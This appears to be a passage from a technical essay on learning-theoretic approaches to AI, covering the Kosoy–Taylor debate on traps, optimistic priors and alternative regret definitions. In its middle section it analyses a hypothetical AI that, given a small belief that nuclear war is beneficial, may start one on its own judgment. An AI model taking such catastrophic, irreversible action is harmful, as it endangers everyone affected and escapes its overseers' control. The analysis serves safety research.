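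The class contains all computable universes and also universes whose inhabitants can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Two agents can therefore model each other without an infinite regress. The true universe then has positive prior weight, a condition called a grain of truth, and the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

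Suppose two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's will defect. The self-predicting agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

When several such agents interact, each converges to a policy that is nearly the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to the other agents' choices. The extension thus preserves Bayes-optimality relative to those beliefs, but this convergence does not guarantee low regret. Like AIXI with the dogmatic prior, such an agent may remain wrong about actions it never tries.

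The grain of truth also depends on a strong assumption. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects to an earlier construction with reflective oracles, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, because many oracles are possible and all the agents must use the same one, which in effect requires someone to coordinate their designs in advance. If an agent meets others built on a different oracle, the true world may again be missing from its prior.

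## Nuclear war and the ozone layer: the debate between Kosoy and Taylor

Humanity has survived so far without ever having an adviser who knew where the traps were. In 2018, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor argued about why in the comments under Kosoy's outline of her programme. Kosoy's follow-up post, *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, describes the debate as being about whether to define intelligence by diminishing regret or just by Bayes-optimality. Traps cause trouble for the regret-based definition, but Bayes-optimality is well defined in any world.

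### Thinking or trial and error

Kosoy hypothesized that people avoid traps mainly because they live in a fairly favourable environment and on some level know it. One person or a small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate to try something unusual. History then roughly resembles learning in episodes, with each human life as one episode, since a fatal mistake ends one life and other people carry on.

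Taylor objected that people also avoid traps by thinking. For example, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because CFCs damage the ozone layer. Under mutually assured destruction, nuclear powers refrain from attacking because they expect retaliation. People recognised both dangers without first losing the ozone layer or fighting a nuclear war. Taylor granted that people learn the principles of thinking, but held that these principles generalise better than learning theory can prove.

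Kosoy replied that "learning" meant only that the agent does not know its environment at the start, so an agent that reasons its way around a trap is also a learner. The important question is which guarantees some algorithm could satisfy. No algorithm can have low regret in every environment, so a definition based on regret has to assume something about the world.

Taylor agreed that some assumption was necessary, such as physical laws that are the same everywhere and at all times, but she did not agree that it is hard to cause a lot of destruction. She also thought that a single life was the wrong unit, because dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy saw no conflict, because in episodic learning each episode builds on earlier ones. Taylor answered that, if so, people would be born with the knowledge and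 would not need history, which consists of summarising data, building models and communicating across time. Kosoy thought this took the analogy too literally. People acquire old knowledge much more easily than they could rediscover it, and the analogy concerned only the kind of performance guarantee that the whole process satisfies.

Kosoy also doubted that the ozone layer was a good test, because CFCs don't let a small group easily destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, governments acted only when some damage was already apparent. This is a fair answer about CFCs, but a few people could start a full-scale nuclear war, which humanity must avoid on the first try. Taylor noted that avoiding such a war takes continual effort.

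Kosoy also argued that evolution has tried out gene sequences without foresight for billions of years and none has destroyed all life on Earth, which would be hard to explain if such destruction were easy. Taylor replied that most species have gone extinct, and that she would not be satisfied with an outcome in which 99 per cent of people die, even if the survivors could rebuild. Life's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no one would exist to observe the result if a gene had killed everything.

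### A fixed prior instead of a guarantee

Kosoy used the two-button panel to ask which assumption could rule out at least one of its two worlds. Taylor wanted to rule out neither, and proposed giving up asymptotic optimality and simply maximising expected utility, even if that meant leaving learning theory, which she considered a good thing. She argued that asymptotic optimality can apply to bounded optimisation problems but not to steering a civilisation.

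Kosoy considered a compromise that would define intelligence by how closely an algorithm approaches Bayes-optimality, and use regret bounds only to guarantee that an AI learns what people know and value. Taylor described her proposal as more like AIXI, with one fixed prior and no guarantee over a broad class of environments. She admitted that specifying the right prior seems hard. She thought learning theory might help with that, or with finding a non-Bayesian algorithm that performs well in the actual world, but she did not expect it to directly produce an algorithm she would trust with big decisions. Kosoy thought they were talking about the same thing, and that she had spoken of approaching Bayes-optimality only because reaching it exactly is intractable even for a few small MDPs.

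She still thought Bayes-optimality was the wrong way to define intelligence, because it would not explain why intelligent agents succeed and because it might be infeasible to approximate.

### Success in one world

Intelligent agents outcompete agents that rely on instinct, and evolution produced general intelligence in a fairly restricted environment. Kosoy found both facts easier to explain if intelligence is effective in all or most worlds than if it is only good on average. An agent that scores 1 in worlds with 99 per cent of the prior weight and 0 in the rest averages 0.99, but it still scores 0 if the actual world is among the rest. Similarly, people who worry about a hostile AI fear that it would kill them in the actual world, not just in imagined ones.

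Bayesian paranoia is one way an agent can fail in a particular world. The hypothesis that lifting one's left arm leads to Hell is rather simple, so a simplicity prior may give it substantial weight. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step with its arm down. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that lifting the arm leads to Hell, where it earns 0, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that lifting it earns 1 per step from then on. Lifting the arm then has an expected value of 0.4 per step, so the Bayes-optimal agent keeps it down. It therefore never sees evidence about lifting, and its probability of Hell stays at 0.6 however far ahead it plans.

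Kosoy suspected that a certain optimism is part of what people mean by rationality. Scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Serious worries came later, when physicists knew enough to point to specific dangers. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the whole atmosphere, and there were later concerns about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. This track record has the same weakness as the one for evolution, because people can only look back on it in a world that survived.

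Taylor thought that evolution could produce a good prior, so having one need not be a coincidence. Suppose that some simple algorithm resembling AIXI takes a prior as a parameter, and that some simple prior does well in our world. Evolution tries many simple priors, so it may produce an animal with this one. In the example of the arm, animals born assigning a probability of 0.6 to Hell would lose out to animals born assigning it 0.1. The survivors would do well in our world but have no guarantee of doing well in others.

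If a good simple prior exists, natural selection explains how an animal comes to have it but not why it exists, so Kosoy's question remains unanswered. Bayesian theory cannot prove that such a prior exists. If physics is simple enough, an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing it and work out everything else, but no similar argument applies to agents with limited computing power.

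Selection in one environment also doesn't explain why human ability is so broad. Kosoy discussed this with another participant, who thought the brain looked like a huge collection of tricks found by trial and error. Kosoy argued that if intelligence were a set of unrelated algorithms for particular problems, selection on prehistoric problems should have produced something that solved almost only those problems. People would then have been about as likely as a random algorithm to reach the Moon. But if there is a simple algorithm that solves a very broad range of problems, trial and error has a fair chance of finding it.

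Taylor suggested as an alternative that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks, like the features of the human body. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, a spine with jointed limbs and fingers, which is probably enough for nearly every physical task people can do. She accepted the alternative as plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter for qualitative performance. The Moon landing is good evidence that human intelligence is general, but it doesn't show that a regret bound is the reason, since a prior that favours the regularities of actual physics would help with both hunting and rocketry.

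### Whether agents could compute it

Kosoy's other objection began as an intuition that approaching Bayes-optimality is feasible for certain learnable classes, for example by posterior sampling where there are no traps, but not in general. She had no proof and asked theoretical computer scientists online. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* says that neither answer would have surprised her much, and that one reply more or less settled the question by showing that the problem is NP-hard when there are traps.

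Kosoy's intuition was right, but the result is only a limited objection to Taylor's proposal, because an agent with a fixed prior has to plan well for that prior, not for every possible prior. Learnability also doesn't make planning easy, as the corridor of forks example showed.

### Exploring the world in layers

To make the idea of a favourable world more precise, Kosoy imagined a series of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂, ..., each more powerful than the last and inheriting what the previous one learned. Evolution might come first, then humanity, then individuals or small groups, and perhaps eventually AI. The world is favourable if A₀ falls into traps at a low rate ε₀, A₁ also has a low rate once A₀ has explored for some time T₀, and so on up the series. The time T₀ must be short enough that ε₀T₀ is far below 1. With one trap per million steps and 10,000 steps of exploration, the risk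 in the first layer is about 1 per cent. If every layer carried this risk, the chance of having hit a trap would reach one half after 69 layers, so in a long series the risk has to shrink from layer to layer.

Taylor saw no need for a long series. At some point the algorithms produce beings that can think, and these beings should use their thinking to steer the future. She was also sure that people cannot fully explore their current layer, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy answered that she meant the opposite, since people already know from earlier layers that nuclear war is a bad idea and can explore this one without starting a war. She wanted to characterise the worlds in which an agent can consistently learn enough about a trap before reaching it.

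Such an assumption can easily be empty. Kosoy noted that any learnable class meets the requirement that some base policy avoids traps in every world of the class, because the policy that learns the class can serve as the base policy. The requirement becomes interesting only with a further limit, such as one on how much computation the base policy uses. The statement that an agent always learns about a trap before reaching it has a similar problem. It describes the whole prior rather than any particular world, and Kosoy was unsure whether it adds anything to the assumption that the prior is learnable.

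### A 5 per cent chance that nuclear war is good

Kosoy pointed out that even existing algorithms don't rely on pure trial and error. A posterior sampling agent doesn't need to try an action it already knows is bad. Taylor asked what happens when the agent is not quite certain. Suppose that an AI assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. In each learning period, it has a 5 per cent chance of drawing this hypothesis and starting a war. If peace provides no evidence either way, the AI will more likely than not have started a war by the 14th period. The chance that it is still at peace after 100 periods is 0.6 per cent.

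A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs starts the war only if it would gain more than 19 times as much in the world where war is beneficial as it would lose in the world where war is harmful.

Evidence gives the posterior sampling agent only limited protection. Suppose that, according to the pro-war hypothesis, each period of peace has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a visible disaster caused by some other technology. If no such disaster is coming, each quiet period lowers the probability of the hypothesis, which falls below 1 per cent after eight periods. But the agent's overall chance of sampling the hypothesis at some point, and so starting a catastrophic war, is still 23 per cent.

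Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or strongly penalise it. The agent's initial policy leans towards peace because peace is more likely to be right, so this policy loses value much faster if war is beneficial. Once the pro-war hypothesis is gone, the agent keeps the peace.

This reply changes the algorithm, because Bayesian updating lowers the probability of a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts the observations badly, not when the agent would do badly if the hypothesis were true. In a follow-up post, Kosoy conceded that, given enough time, posterior sampling "is more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap", so Taylor's objection holds for the unmodified algorithm. Kosoy thought one might formalise the change as the search for a fixed point.

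### The optimistic prior

She later wrote down an equation for such a fixed point. It starts from an ordinary universal prior w₀ and defines an optimistic prior w by

w(μ) = w₀(μ) · exp(−β · Reg(π, μ)) / Z.

Here π is a slightly perturbed version of the Bayes-optimal policy for w, β is a positive number, and Z scales the weights so that they add up to 1. A world gets less weight if the agent would have high regret in it. The policy and the prior depend on each other, so a solution is a policy and a prior that are mutually consistent. Kosoy compared it to an equilibrium in a cooperative game in which one player chooses the world, the other chooses the policy, and both want low regret. A larger β means more optimism about being able to learn the world. The perturbation makes the agent err occasionally, and represents optimism about being able to learn despite errors.

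Without the perturbation, the nuclear example has more than one solution if β = 5 and the wrong choice has a regret of 1 in either world. An AI that keeps the peace has a regret of 1 if war is beneficial and 0 if it is disastrous, so the probability that war is beneficial falls from 5 per cent to about 0.035 per cent. Peace remains the best policy, so this is a solution. Unfortunately, starting the war is also a solution. An AI that does so has a regret of 1 if war is disastrous, so that hypothesis loses weight instead. The AI becomes 89 per cent sure that war is beneficial, which makes war its best policy.

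Kosoy suggested that one might accept only Pareto-efficient equilibria. This would select peace, because the expected regret is about 0.0004 in the first solution and 0.11 in the second. It would not help with the two-button panel when the prior is even. One solution there makes the agent 99 per cent sure that A is the good button, another makes it equally sure that B is, and the agent has no evidence for either.

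Taylor called the equation a hack. In her view, an agent following the resulting policy assumes that its environment is favorable in general, as if by magic, and not in the specific ways one would expect from knowledge of the world. She compared this to assuming that things tend to end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

The paranoid agent shows what is missing. If it keeps its arm down and never errs, it has no regret in the world where lifting the arm leads to Hell and a regret of 0.5 in the other world. With β = 5, the equation raises the probability it gives to the Hell world from 60 to 95 per cent. Suppose instead that the agent plans a million steps ahead and lifts its arm by accident about once in a thousand steps. The first accident sends it to Hell in one world, while in the other it learns something useful. The regrets are now roughly swapped, so the probability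 of the Hell world falls to 11 per cent and the agent lifts its arm on purpose.

The perturbation removes the paranoia, but it can be disastrous in the nuclear example. If one accidental action could start a war, even a peaceful AI would have a regret close to 1 in the world where war is disastrous. Under the equation, the AI would discount that world and become 89 per cent sure that war is beneficial. If starting a war takes 20 deliberate actions in a row, accidents will practically never cause one, and the peaceful solution remains. Whether this kind of optimism is safe therefore depends on how much deliberate effort a catastrophe takes, which the equation doesn't include.

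### What might make our world favourable

Taylor suggested several features of the universe that could play the part of gravity in such a theory. Physical laws act locally and are the same throughout space and time. Most effects of an action eventually dissipate, for instance into heat. The butterfly effect supports this, because effects that nobody can predict can be treated statistically. In the long run, an earthquake matters mostly for how much it reduced people's health and productivity. When a small change does have large and predictable effects, as in a computer, some agent has often built and maintained the system, and at least some agents can understand it.

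Small things can also serve as models of big ones, as a city does for a nation. Many copies of an agent can try different strategies, and the successful copies can take over the resources of those that fail. Parents make their children's surroundings safer, and AI designers give an AI a prior they expect to be useful, so an agent can infer something from the fact that somebody made it. Taylor had no elegant theory that combined these observations.

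Kosoy found them reasonable and thought that much of the list reduced to one assumption: for humanity as a whole, the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. She used "optimisation power" to mean roughly how far a policy departs from some baseline. Macroscopic physics is not reversible, but Kosoy thought it might be effectively reversible given a reliable long-term source of usable energy, such as the sun. The assumption could also allow local irreversible changes, provided there is enough space. It fits most early experiments with electricity and chemistry. It is much less reassuring about nuclear arsenals, which are the product of a great deal of optimisation. Kosoy had remarked in her outline that her hypothesis did not bode well for humanity's chances of surviving AI.

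She also looked for principles that would allow more than reversibility does. If physical laws are analytic functions, their behaviour in a small region determines their behaviour everywhere. An arbitrary program, however, can contain an "if" clause that takes effect only outside the region studied so far, such as the hypothesis that lifting one's arm leads to Hell. Analytic laws would let an agent learn about distant dangers from safe experiments nearby, but finding the best policy in such worlds is infeasible in general.

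By this point, the two agreed on much of what makes a prior good. Kosoy expected evolution to provide a compressed description of actual physics, simple enough to evolve and accurate enough to give the true environment a high probability. This is close to the fixed, well-chosen prior that Taylor wanted. But Kosoy added that the prior should be approximately learnable, since otherwise good beliefs would not lead to good performance.

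Taylor did not expect our world to be one where an agent always learns about a trap before reaching it. She found the research interesting, but objected to the idea that algorithms designed only for such worlds would be safe in ours. She thought a roughly Bayesian agent had a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes by using what it knew, but that no asymptotically optimal agent could be useful and also have a decent chance of avoiding them. A later theorem by Cohen, Catt and Hutter supports her claim about asymptotically optimal agents when the limit is in elapsed time. Kosoy's criterion uses the limit in γ instead, because the limit in elapsed time gives up most of the utility, a point Kosoy credited to Taylor.

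### Later statements

In a 2021 explanation of Kosoy's approach, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that a Bayesian agent could serve as a benchmark, so that theorists could prove how other algorithms compare with it even if nobody ever builds one. Kosoy replied that she was making a stronger claim, that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She believed that this included deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, although nobody yet knew how to describe the right prior or the rate of learning.

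The claim depends heavily on the word "natural". If a prior gives all its weight to a world where every action earns the same reward, every algorithm has zero regret under it. The prior must also be learnable, which rules out the universal prior over all computable environments. But the agent need not use that prior, so an agent of the kind Taylor proposed could still pass the test.

Kosoy also returned to how humanity avoided traps. She answered that successful agents start from a safe baseline policy. Individuals get theirs from other people, and civilisation gets part of its baseline from inborn instincts. For both civilisation and evolution, the rest comes from locality and thermodynamics, because random actions are unlikely to cause irreversible global damage. Two items from Taylor's list are therefore central to her answer.

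In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* repeated the argument from success in one universe and added its converse, that without guarantees for particular worlds, it is unclear why the algorithms that do well in our universe should be Bayes-optimal. In 2018, Kosoy had approached the problem of traps by asking which worlds to exclude. Now she attributed the problem to the way theorists conventionally define guarantees, not to the agent. She also acknowledged that the choice of prior matters in a world with traps, though perhaps not critically, and that designers of a safe AI might have to shape its prior to deal with traps.

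*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a research direction close to Taylor's original point that people avoid disasters by thinking. Kosoy describes a "metacognitive" agent that can act in the outside world and also run programs it chooses and learn from their outputs. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error even when experimenting with its environment would be unsafe. If it survives long enough, it can use what it has learned to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that contains traps. Running programs still carries some risk, since one of them might exploit a flaw in the agent's hardware.

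## What a regret defined relative to a prior would need

If the fault lies in how theorists define guarantees, as Kosoy argued in 2023, a better definition should excuse an agent for what it had no way to know and still count what it failed to learn. The obvious way to excuse unavoidable ignorance is to subtract it. For a prior w with mixture ξ, this leaves only the agent's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value:

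BReg(π, w) − min BReg(·, w) = V*(ξ) − V(π, ξ).

Some policy always has a shortfall of 0, however many traps the class contains, and the division of the prior into hypotheses no longer matters.

If regret is the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value, minimizing it is just Bayes-optimality, with the same weakness for bad priors. Leike and Hutter can build their dogmatic prior around inaction, so that doing nothing comes as close to the Bayes-optimal value as they like. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 per step by staying idle. It gives probability 10/11 to a world where working leads to Hell (zero reward forever) and 1/11 to a world where working earns 1 per step. Working is then worth about 0.09 per step on average, so the agent stays idle. Its shortfall is 0 even if working is in fact harmless and the agent loses 0.8 per step forever by staying idle.

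Comparing the agent with a policy that knows the true world would reveal this loss. But when there are traps, no agent can keep its regret against that policy small in every world. At the two-button panel, this regret is at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds. A useful definition therefore needs a comparison policy that knows more than the agent does at the start, but not everything.

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form for such comparisons. They call the information that the comparison policy receives the learning target. Suppose an agent forecasts the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and pays the log loss. If the target is empty, the comparison policy knows no more than the agent does, and an optimal forecaster has no regret from the start. If the target is the whole list of future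 tosses, the regret never vanishes. The coin's bias is a more useful target. For a bell-shaped prior over the log odds of heads, an optimal forecaster's regret per toss after T tosses is at most

(ln(1 + 2T) + 1)/(2T),

which is about 0.03 after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 10,000. In these terms, the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value has an empty target, and ordinary regret has the whole environment as its target.

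Kumar and colleagues stress that the agent and its world do not determine the target. They say that for a target to be useful, a policy that knows it should take little compute to run and earn enough reward, and an agent should be able to learn enough about the target in a reasonable time.

### Six requirements

The test worlds make these conditions more specific and add others:

- The division between ignorance and chance must follow from some principle. If A is the good button with probability p = 0.9, pressing it has a Bayesian regret of 0.1 when X and Y are two hypotheses and 0 when they form one world with a coin in it.
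- The comparison policy must not use facts that the agent had no way to discover, such as which button is fatal.
- Some agent must be able to make the regret small, and a bound should give the rate. A guarantee that takes effect only after the agent has tried every password is of little use.
- A prior that keeps the agent from learning must count against it, or the idle agent gets a perfect score.
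- A change of reference computer should have only a limited effect. Kolmogorov complexity changes by a bounded number of bits, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure has no comparable property, except in a limit where all scores go to 0.
- Someone must be able to compute or estimate the regret, and the comparison policy should not need more computing power than an agent could have.

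Some problems have a natural division between ignorance and chance. If the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability, de Finetti's theorem lets us treat them as independent draws from one fixed but unknown source. Kumar and colleagues regard that source as the natural target, and they give a weaker condition of the same kind for MDPs. The theorem does not help with the panel, because the agent presses only once and so there is no series of observations.

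### Separating structure from chance

Under epistemic regret, Kosoy's own proposal, purely random information such as a password counts as chance, so the comparison policy is not given it either.

To separate such information from the rest, Kosoy borrows a concept called sophistication from algorithmic statistics. Take a string x and look for a program q that produces x from an input y. The program must halt on every input, and together the two must describe x almost as briefly as possible:

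|q| + |y| ≤ K(x) + c,

where the vertical bars denote length in bits and c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program q that meets this condition. The program holds the structure in x, and the input holds the random details. For example, the record of a million fair coin tosses has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but its sophistication is only a few bits, because the program can simply copy its input.

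Suppose the rules of the password terminal take 100 bits to describe and the password takes 20. A 100-bit program can build the terminal for any password given as input, so the sophistication is about 100 bits. The 1,048,576 possible terminals become one world in which the password is random. A comparison policy that knows this world but not the password also has to search, so an agent that tries the passwords in turn has no regret.

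This definition also works for an agent that does not search. At γ = 0.9999, the best search is worth only about 0.0005, so an agent that never touches the keys loses almost nothing and has almost no regret. For an agent that plans a hundred million steps ahead, a search is worth 0.9, so never touching the keys has a regret of 0.9.

Kosoy hopes for a regret bound for individual worlds that could grow slowly with a world's sophistication. The bound would have to grow exponentially with the amount of random information, since each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible passwords. A more general version would replace the single MDP with a computable distribution over a family of MDPs. This would cover MDPs with uncomputable transition probabilities, because a simple program can describe the family even if it cannot describe each member.

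Another response is to assume that passwords do not occur. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Ronca and De Giacomo do this for MDPs whose states the agent must work out from its past observations. They require that an agent acting at random has a good chance of reaching every state. Kosoy finds this condition too narrow. It excludes the 20-digit terminal, where fewer than one in a million random attempts succeed.

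A weak point of the definition is that no choice of the allowance c gives the right answer for both the agent at the panel and the idle agent. The descriptions of worlds X and Y differ in only one bit, which specifies the good button. With an allowance of a few bits, this bit can move from the program to the input. The two worlds then merge and pressing A has no regret, as it should. But the descriptions of the idle agent's two worlds also differ in only one bit, which specifies whether working leads to Hell. If that bit counts as chance, the comparison policy stays idle too. If it counts as structure, the idle agent has a regret of 0.8 in the harmless world, but then the unlucky agent at the panel has a regret of 1 in Y.

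A large enough allowance would let the program copy its input for any world, leaving the comparison policy with no information about the world. Kosoy notes that choosing c may require care and gives one possible value as an example. The choice of reference computer also matters, because the allowance is a few bits long and a compiler of that length can move information from one side to the other.

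No program can compute sophistication exactly, so an agent would need a version that limits running time. Bayesian inference with a time-limited simplicity prior is NP-hard, partly because of pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. To predict such a sequence, an agent would have to find the seed, which has no structure. Kosoy has conjectured that if seeds are treated as chance, a fast algorithm could achieve low epistemic regret even with a time-limited simplicity prior. The conjecture presupposes a time-limited theory of sophistication.

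### Comparing with what the agent could safely discover

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also suggests comparing the agent with the best policy that uses only discoverably safe actions, those that an expanding safety envelope can eventually include.

The comparison policy doesn't exist at the two-button panel because no action there is safe. Each button is fatal in one of the worlds, and waiting is fatal in both. Suppose instead that the agent can stay at the panel forever for a reward of 0.8 per step, which is what the comparison policy then does. With p = 0.9, an agent that presses A has a regret of −0.2 in X and 0.8 in Y, which averages to −0.1. An agent can therefore improve its average score by taking a risk that the comparison policy isn't allowed to take.

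This standard is even more lenient toward the idle agent than Bayes-optimality is. Working is not discoverably safe as long as the agent assigns any probability to the world where working leads to Hell, so the comparison policy stays idle. A Bayes-optimal agent would start working once the probability of Hell fell below 0.8, but under this standard an idle agent has no regret even when that probability is one in a million.

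Kosoy acknowledges that with a rich prior, an agent can discover safe actions only approximately. One remedy could be to find a similar prior under which the agent could discover enough safe actions, and require performance in proportion to the similarity. If the probability of Hell is 0.01, leaving that world out changes the prior by 0.01, so the agent should earn at least 0.99 on average. An idle agent would clearly fail. In the panel with p = 0.9, leaving out Y changes the prior by 0.1, so the agent should earn at least 0.9, which is exactly the Bayes-optimal value. But with the dogmatic prior, leaving out Hell changes the prior by 0.91, so the agent needs to earn only 0.09, and an idle agent would pass because it earns 0.2.

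In the password world every action is safe, so the comparison policy can be the one that types the right password immediately. The searching agent's regret is still above 0.99. This definition accounts for what an agent can safely do, but not for what it can find out in time.

### Comparing with what the agent could compute

Since planning with traps is NP-hard, an agent may fall short of the Bayes-optimal value even with an excellent prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to measure how close an efficient algorithm can come. It fixes a prior over MDPs and a simple reference policy π₀, whose action depends only on the current state. A natural form of the approximation ratio is then

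[V(π, ξ) − V(π₀, ξ)] / [V*(ξ) − V(π₀, ξ)].

The ratio is 1 for a Bayes-optimal policy and 0 for the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy at the panel is to toss a fair coin, and p = 0.9. Then pressing A has a ratio of 1, pressing A with probability 0.9 has a ratio of 0.8, and pressing B has a ratio of −1.

For many NP-hard problems, researchers know the best ratio that an efficient algorithm can guarantee, and Kosoy thinks a similar result may be possible for Bayesian planning. The corridor of forks shows how much would depend on the reference policy, π₀. Random turns reach Heaven in seven-eighths of the hypotheses on average. Their ratio is 0.875 if π₀ always goes to Hell and a perfect list of turns exists, but 0 if π₀ itself turns at random. In the second case, an efficient algorithm that guaranteed a ratio of even 0.01 would solve every NP problem efficiently, because doing noticeably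 better than random turns is NP-hard in the corridor.

Kosoy has also left open how hard exact planning is. It is at least NP-hard, but it may also be PSPACE-hard, a stronger condition met by problems such as finding the best move in many two-player games. If it is PSPACE-hard, Kosoy considers a result about the best possible ratio much less likely.

This kind of ratio is useful for judging planners, but as a definition of intelligence it has the same dilemma, because it measures only closeness to Bayes-optimality. The idle agent has a ratio of 1 for any reference policy that does worse than idling.

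Kumar and colleagues build the agent's limits into the objective, which is to maximize long-run average reward with a given amount of computation per step. In one version, they limit the agent's memory to a fixed number of bits and show that regret can then persist even in a very simple world.

An agent sees a stream of bits and earns 1 for each one it predicts correctly. At each step, the bit flips with a fixed probability that the agent does not know, either 0.1 or 0.8, with both equally likely. An agent with enough memory learns which it is and earns 0.9 or 0.8 per step, for an average of 0.85. An agent with a single bit of memory can remember the latest bit, but then it cannot also track how often the bits have flipped. The average flip probability is 0.45, so it always predicts no flip and earns 0.9 in one case and 0.2 in the other. Its average is 0.55, and its regret stays at 0.3 per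 step.

Kumar and colleagues present this as the best policy for such an agent, but the agent can do slightly better by randomizing. If it bets on a flip with probability 0.6 after a wrong guess and always bets against one after a right guess, it earns about 0.61 on average. Even so, no one-bit agent can make the best prediction in both cases, so some regret always remains. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reasonable learning target depends on the capacity of the agents being considered. A target that a large agent can learn may be as unlearnable for a small one as a long password.

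Average reward does not depend on how long the agent takes to learn. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can waste its first 10,000 steps without lowering its score. They expect this problem to matter less in worlds that keep changing, where a slow learner falls behind again and again. The password world supports that expectation if the password changes every hundred million steps. An agent that tries the passwords in turn then earns about 0.9 per step. One that types at random needs no memory beyond the digits on the screen and still earns about 0.79. If the password never changes, both have a long-run average of 1.

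The objective does not protect against a bad prior. Kumar and colleagues describe the environment by a single set of forecasts that express the designer's beliefs, which is again the mixture ξ. For the idle agent, the expected average reward is 0.2 for idling and 0.09 for working, so idling maximises the objective at any capacity.

### Looking beyond a single prior

One way to keep a bad prior from excusing its owner is to judge the agent by several priors at once. Vinayak Pathak, commenting online on infra-Bayesianism, proposed taking a set W of priors and measuring an agent by its worst Bayesian regret over the set:

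max over w in W of BReg(π, w).

If W contains only one prior, this is ordinary Bayesian regret. If W contains every distribution over the hypotheses, this is the regret in the worst world. Other sets give standards between these two.

Suppose that, at the panel, W contains every prior with p between 0.7 and 0.9. Pressing A has a Bayesian regret of 1 − p, which is at most 0.3, and no other policy has a lower maximum. If W also includes p = 0.5, no policy can have a maximum below 0.5, because every policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.5 under that prior. If W extends below 0.5 as well, only tossing a fair coin keeps the maximum at 0.5. Lowering the smallest p that an agent allows from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore changes its best policy from pressing A to tossing a coin.

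The same method shows that the idle agent does badly. Let W contain every prior that gives Hell a probability between 0.01 and 0.91. Idling has a worst Bayesian regret of 0.79, reached when Hell is unlikely, while working has a worst regret of 0.18. The best policy works with probability 0.8 and has a worst regret of 0.16. The standard does not help in the password world, where a set that includes the even prior gives a regret above 0.99.

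The measure now depends on the choice of W. If W contains the priors of all universal machines, some of them put nearly all their weight on X and others on Y, and the measure becomes worst-case regret again. One could restrict W to machines with short compilers to and from the agent's own machine, but the compilers would have to be extremely short. One-bit compilers can change the relative weight of two worlds by a factor of four. Odds of nine to one at the panel may then fall to nine to four, so A is still the more likely button. Two-bit compilers allow a factor of 16, so the odds may fall to nine to sixteen, and the agent should toss a coin.

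Pathak asked what results exist for this kind of regret. A related theory covers infra-Bayesian agents, whose laws leave some probabilities unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the most general known theory of regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning to these agents, though with somewhat looser bounds. The infra-Bayesian theory compares the agent with what a policy can guarantee under a law, so it doesn't settle Pathak's question about sets of priors.

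### Judging the agent by the situations it reaches

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a prior. They argue that real agents can never return to an earlier state of the world, so a high average reward may only mean that the agent was lucky in where it ended up. They prefer to ask whether the agent does well in the situations it actually reaches.

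Their measure uses deviations. A deviation φ is a rule that changes the agent's policy in a systematic way, for example by replacing one action with another or by substituting a fixed policy. At each step t, one compares what the changed policy would earn from that point on with what the agent's own policy would earn. Scaled to the values used so far, the deviation regret over T steps is

ρ_T(φ) = (1/T) · Σ [V(φ(π), μ | h_t) − V(π, μ | h_t)],

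where h_t is the history that the agent has at step t and the sum runs over all T steps. An agent meets the standard for a set of deviations if this average goes to 0 for each of them. An earlier version by Bowling and Elelimy (2025), under the same title, calls such an agent hindsight rational.

One of their examples has two states, and the agent starts in the better one. Staying there gives a reward of 2 per step, staying in the other state gives 1, and switching gives −10. The discount factor γ is 1/2. An agent that explores will eventually switch to the worse state, where staying gives a discounted total of 2, whereas staying in the better state would have given 4. Ordinary regret counts that loss, but deviation regret compares the agent only with what is possible from its present state, where staying is now best. If γ were above 11/12, going back would be better than staying, and deviation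 regret would penalise an agent that stayed.

In another example, the agent's first action determines whether it will endlessly play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or Go against a strong opponent. The agent knows nothing about the two actions beforehand, so its total reward depends mostly on whether its first move was lucky. Deviation regret depends instead on how well the agent adapts to whichever game it gets. Elelimy and colleagues concede that the measure cannot rank all agents, because two agents may face quite different situations.

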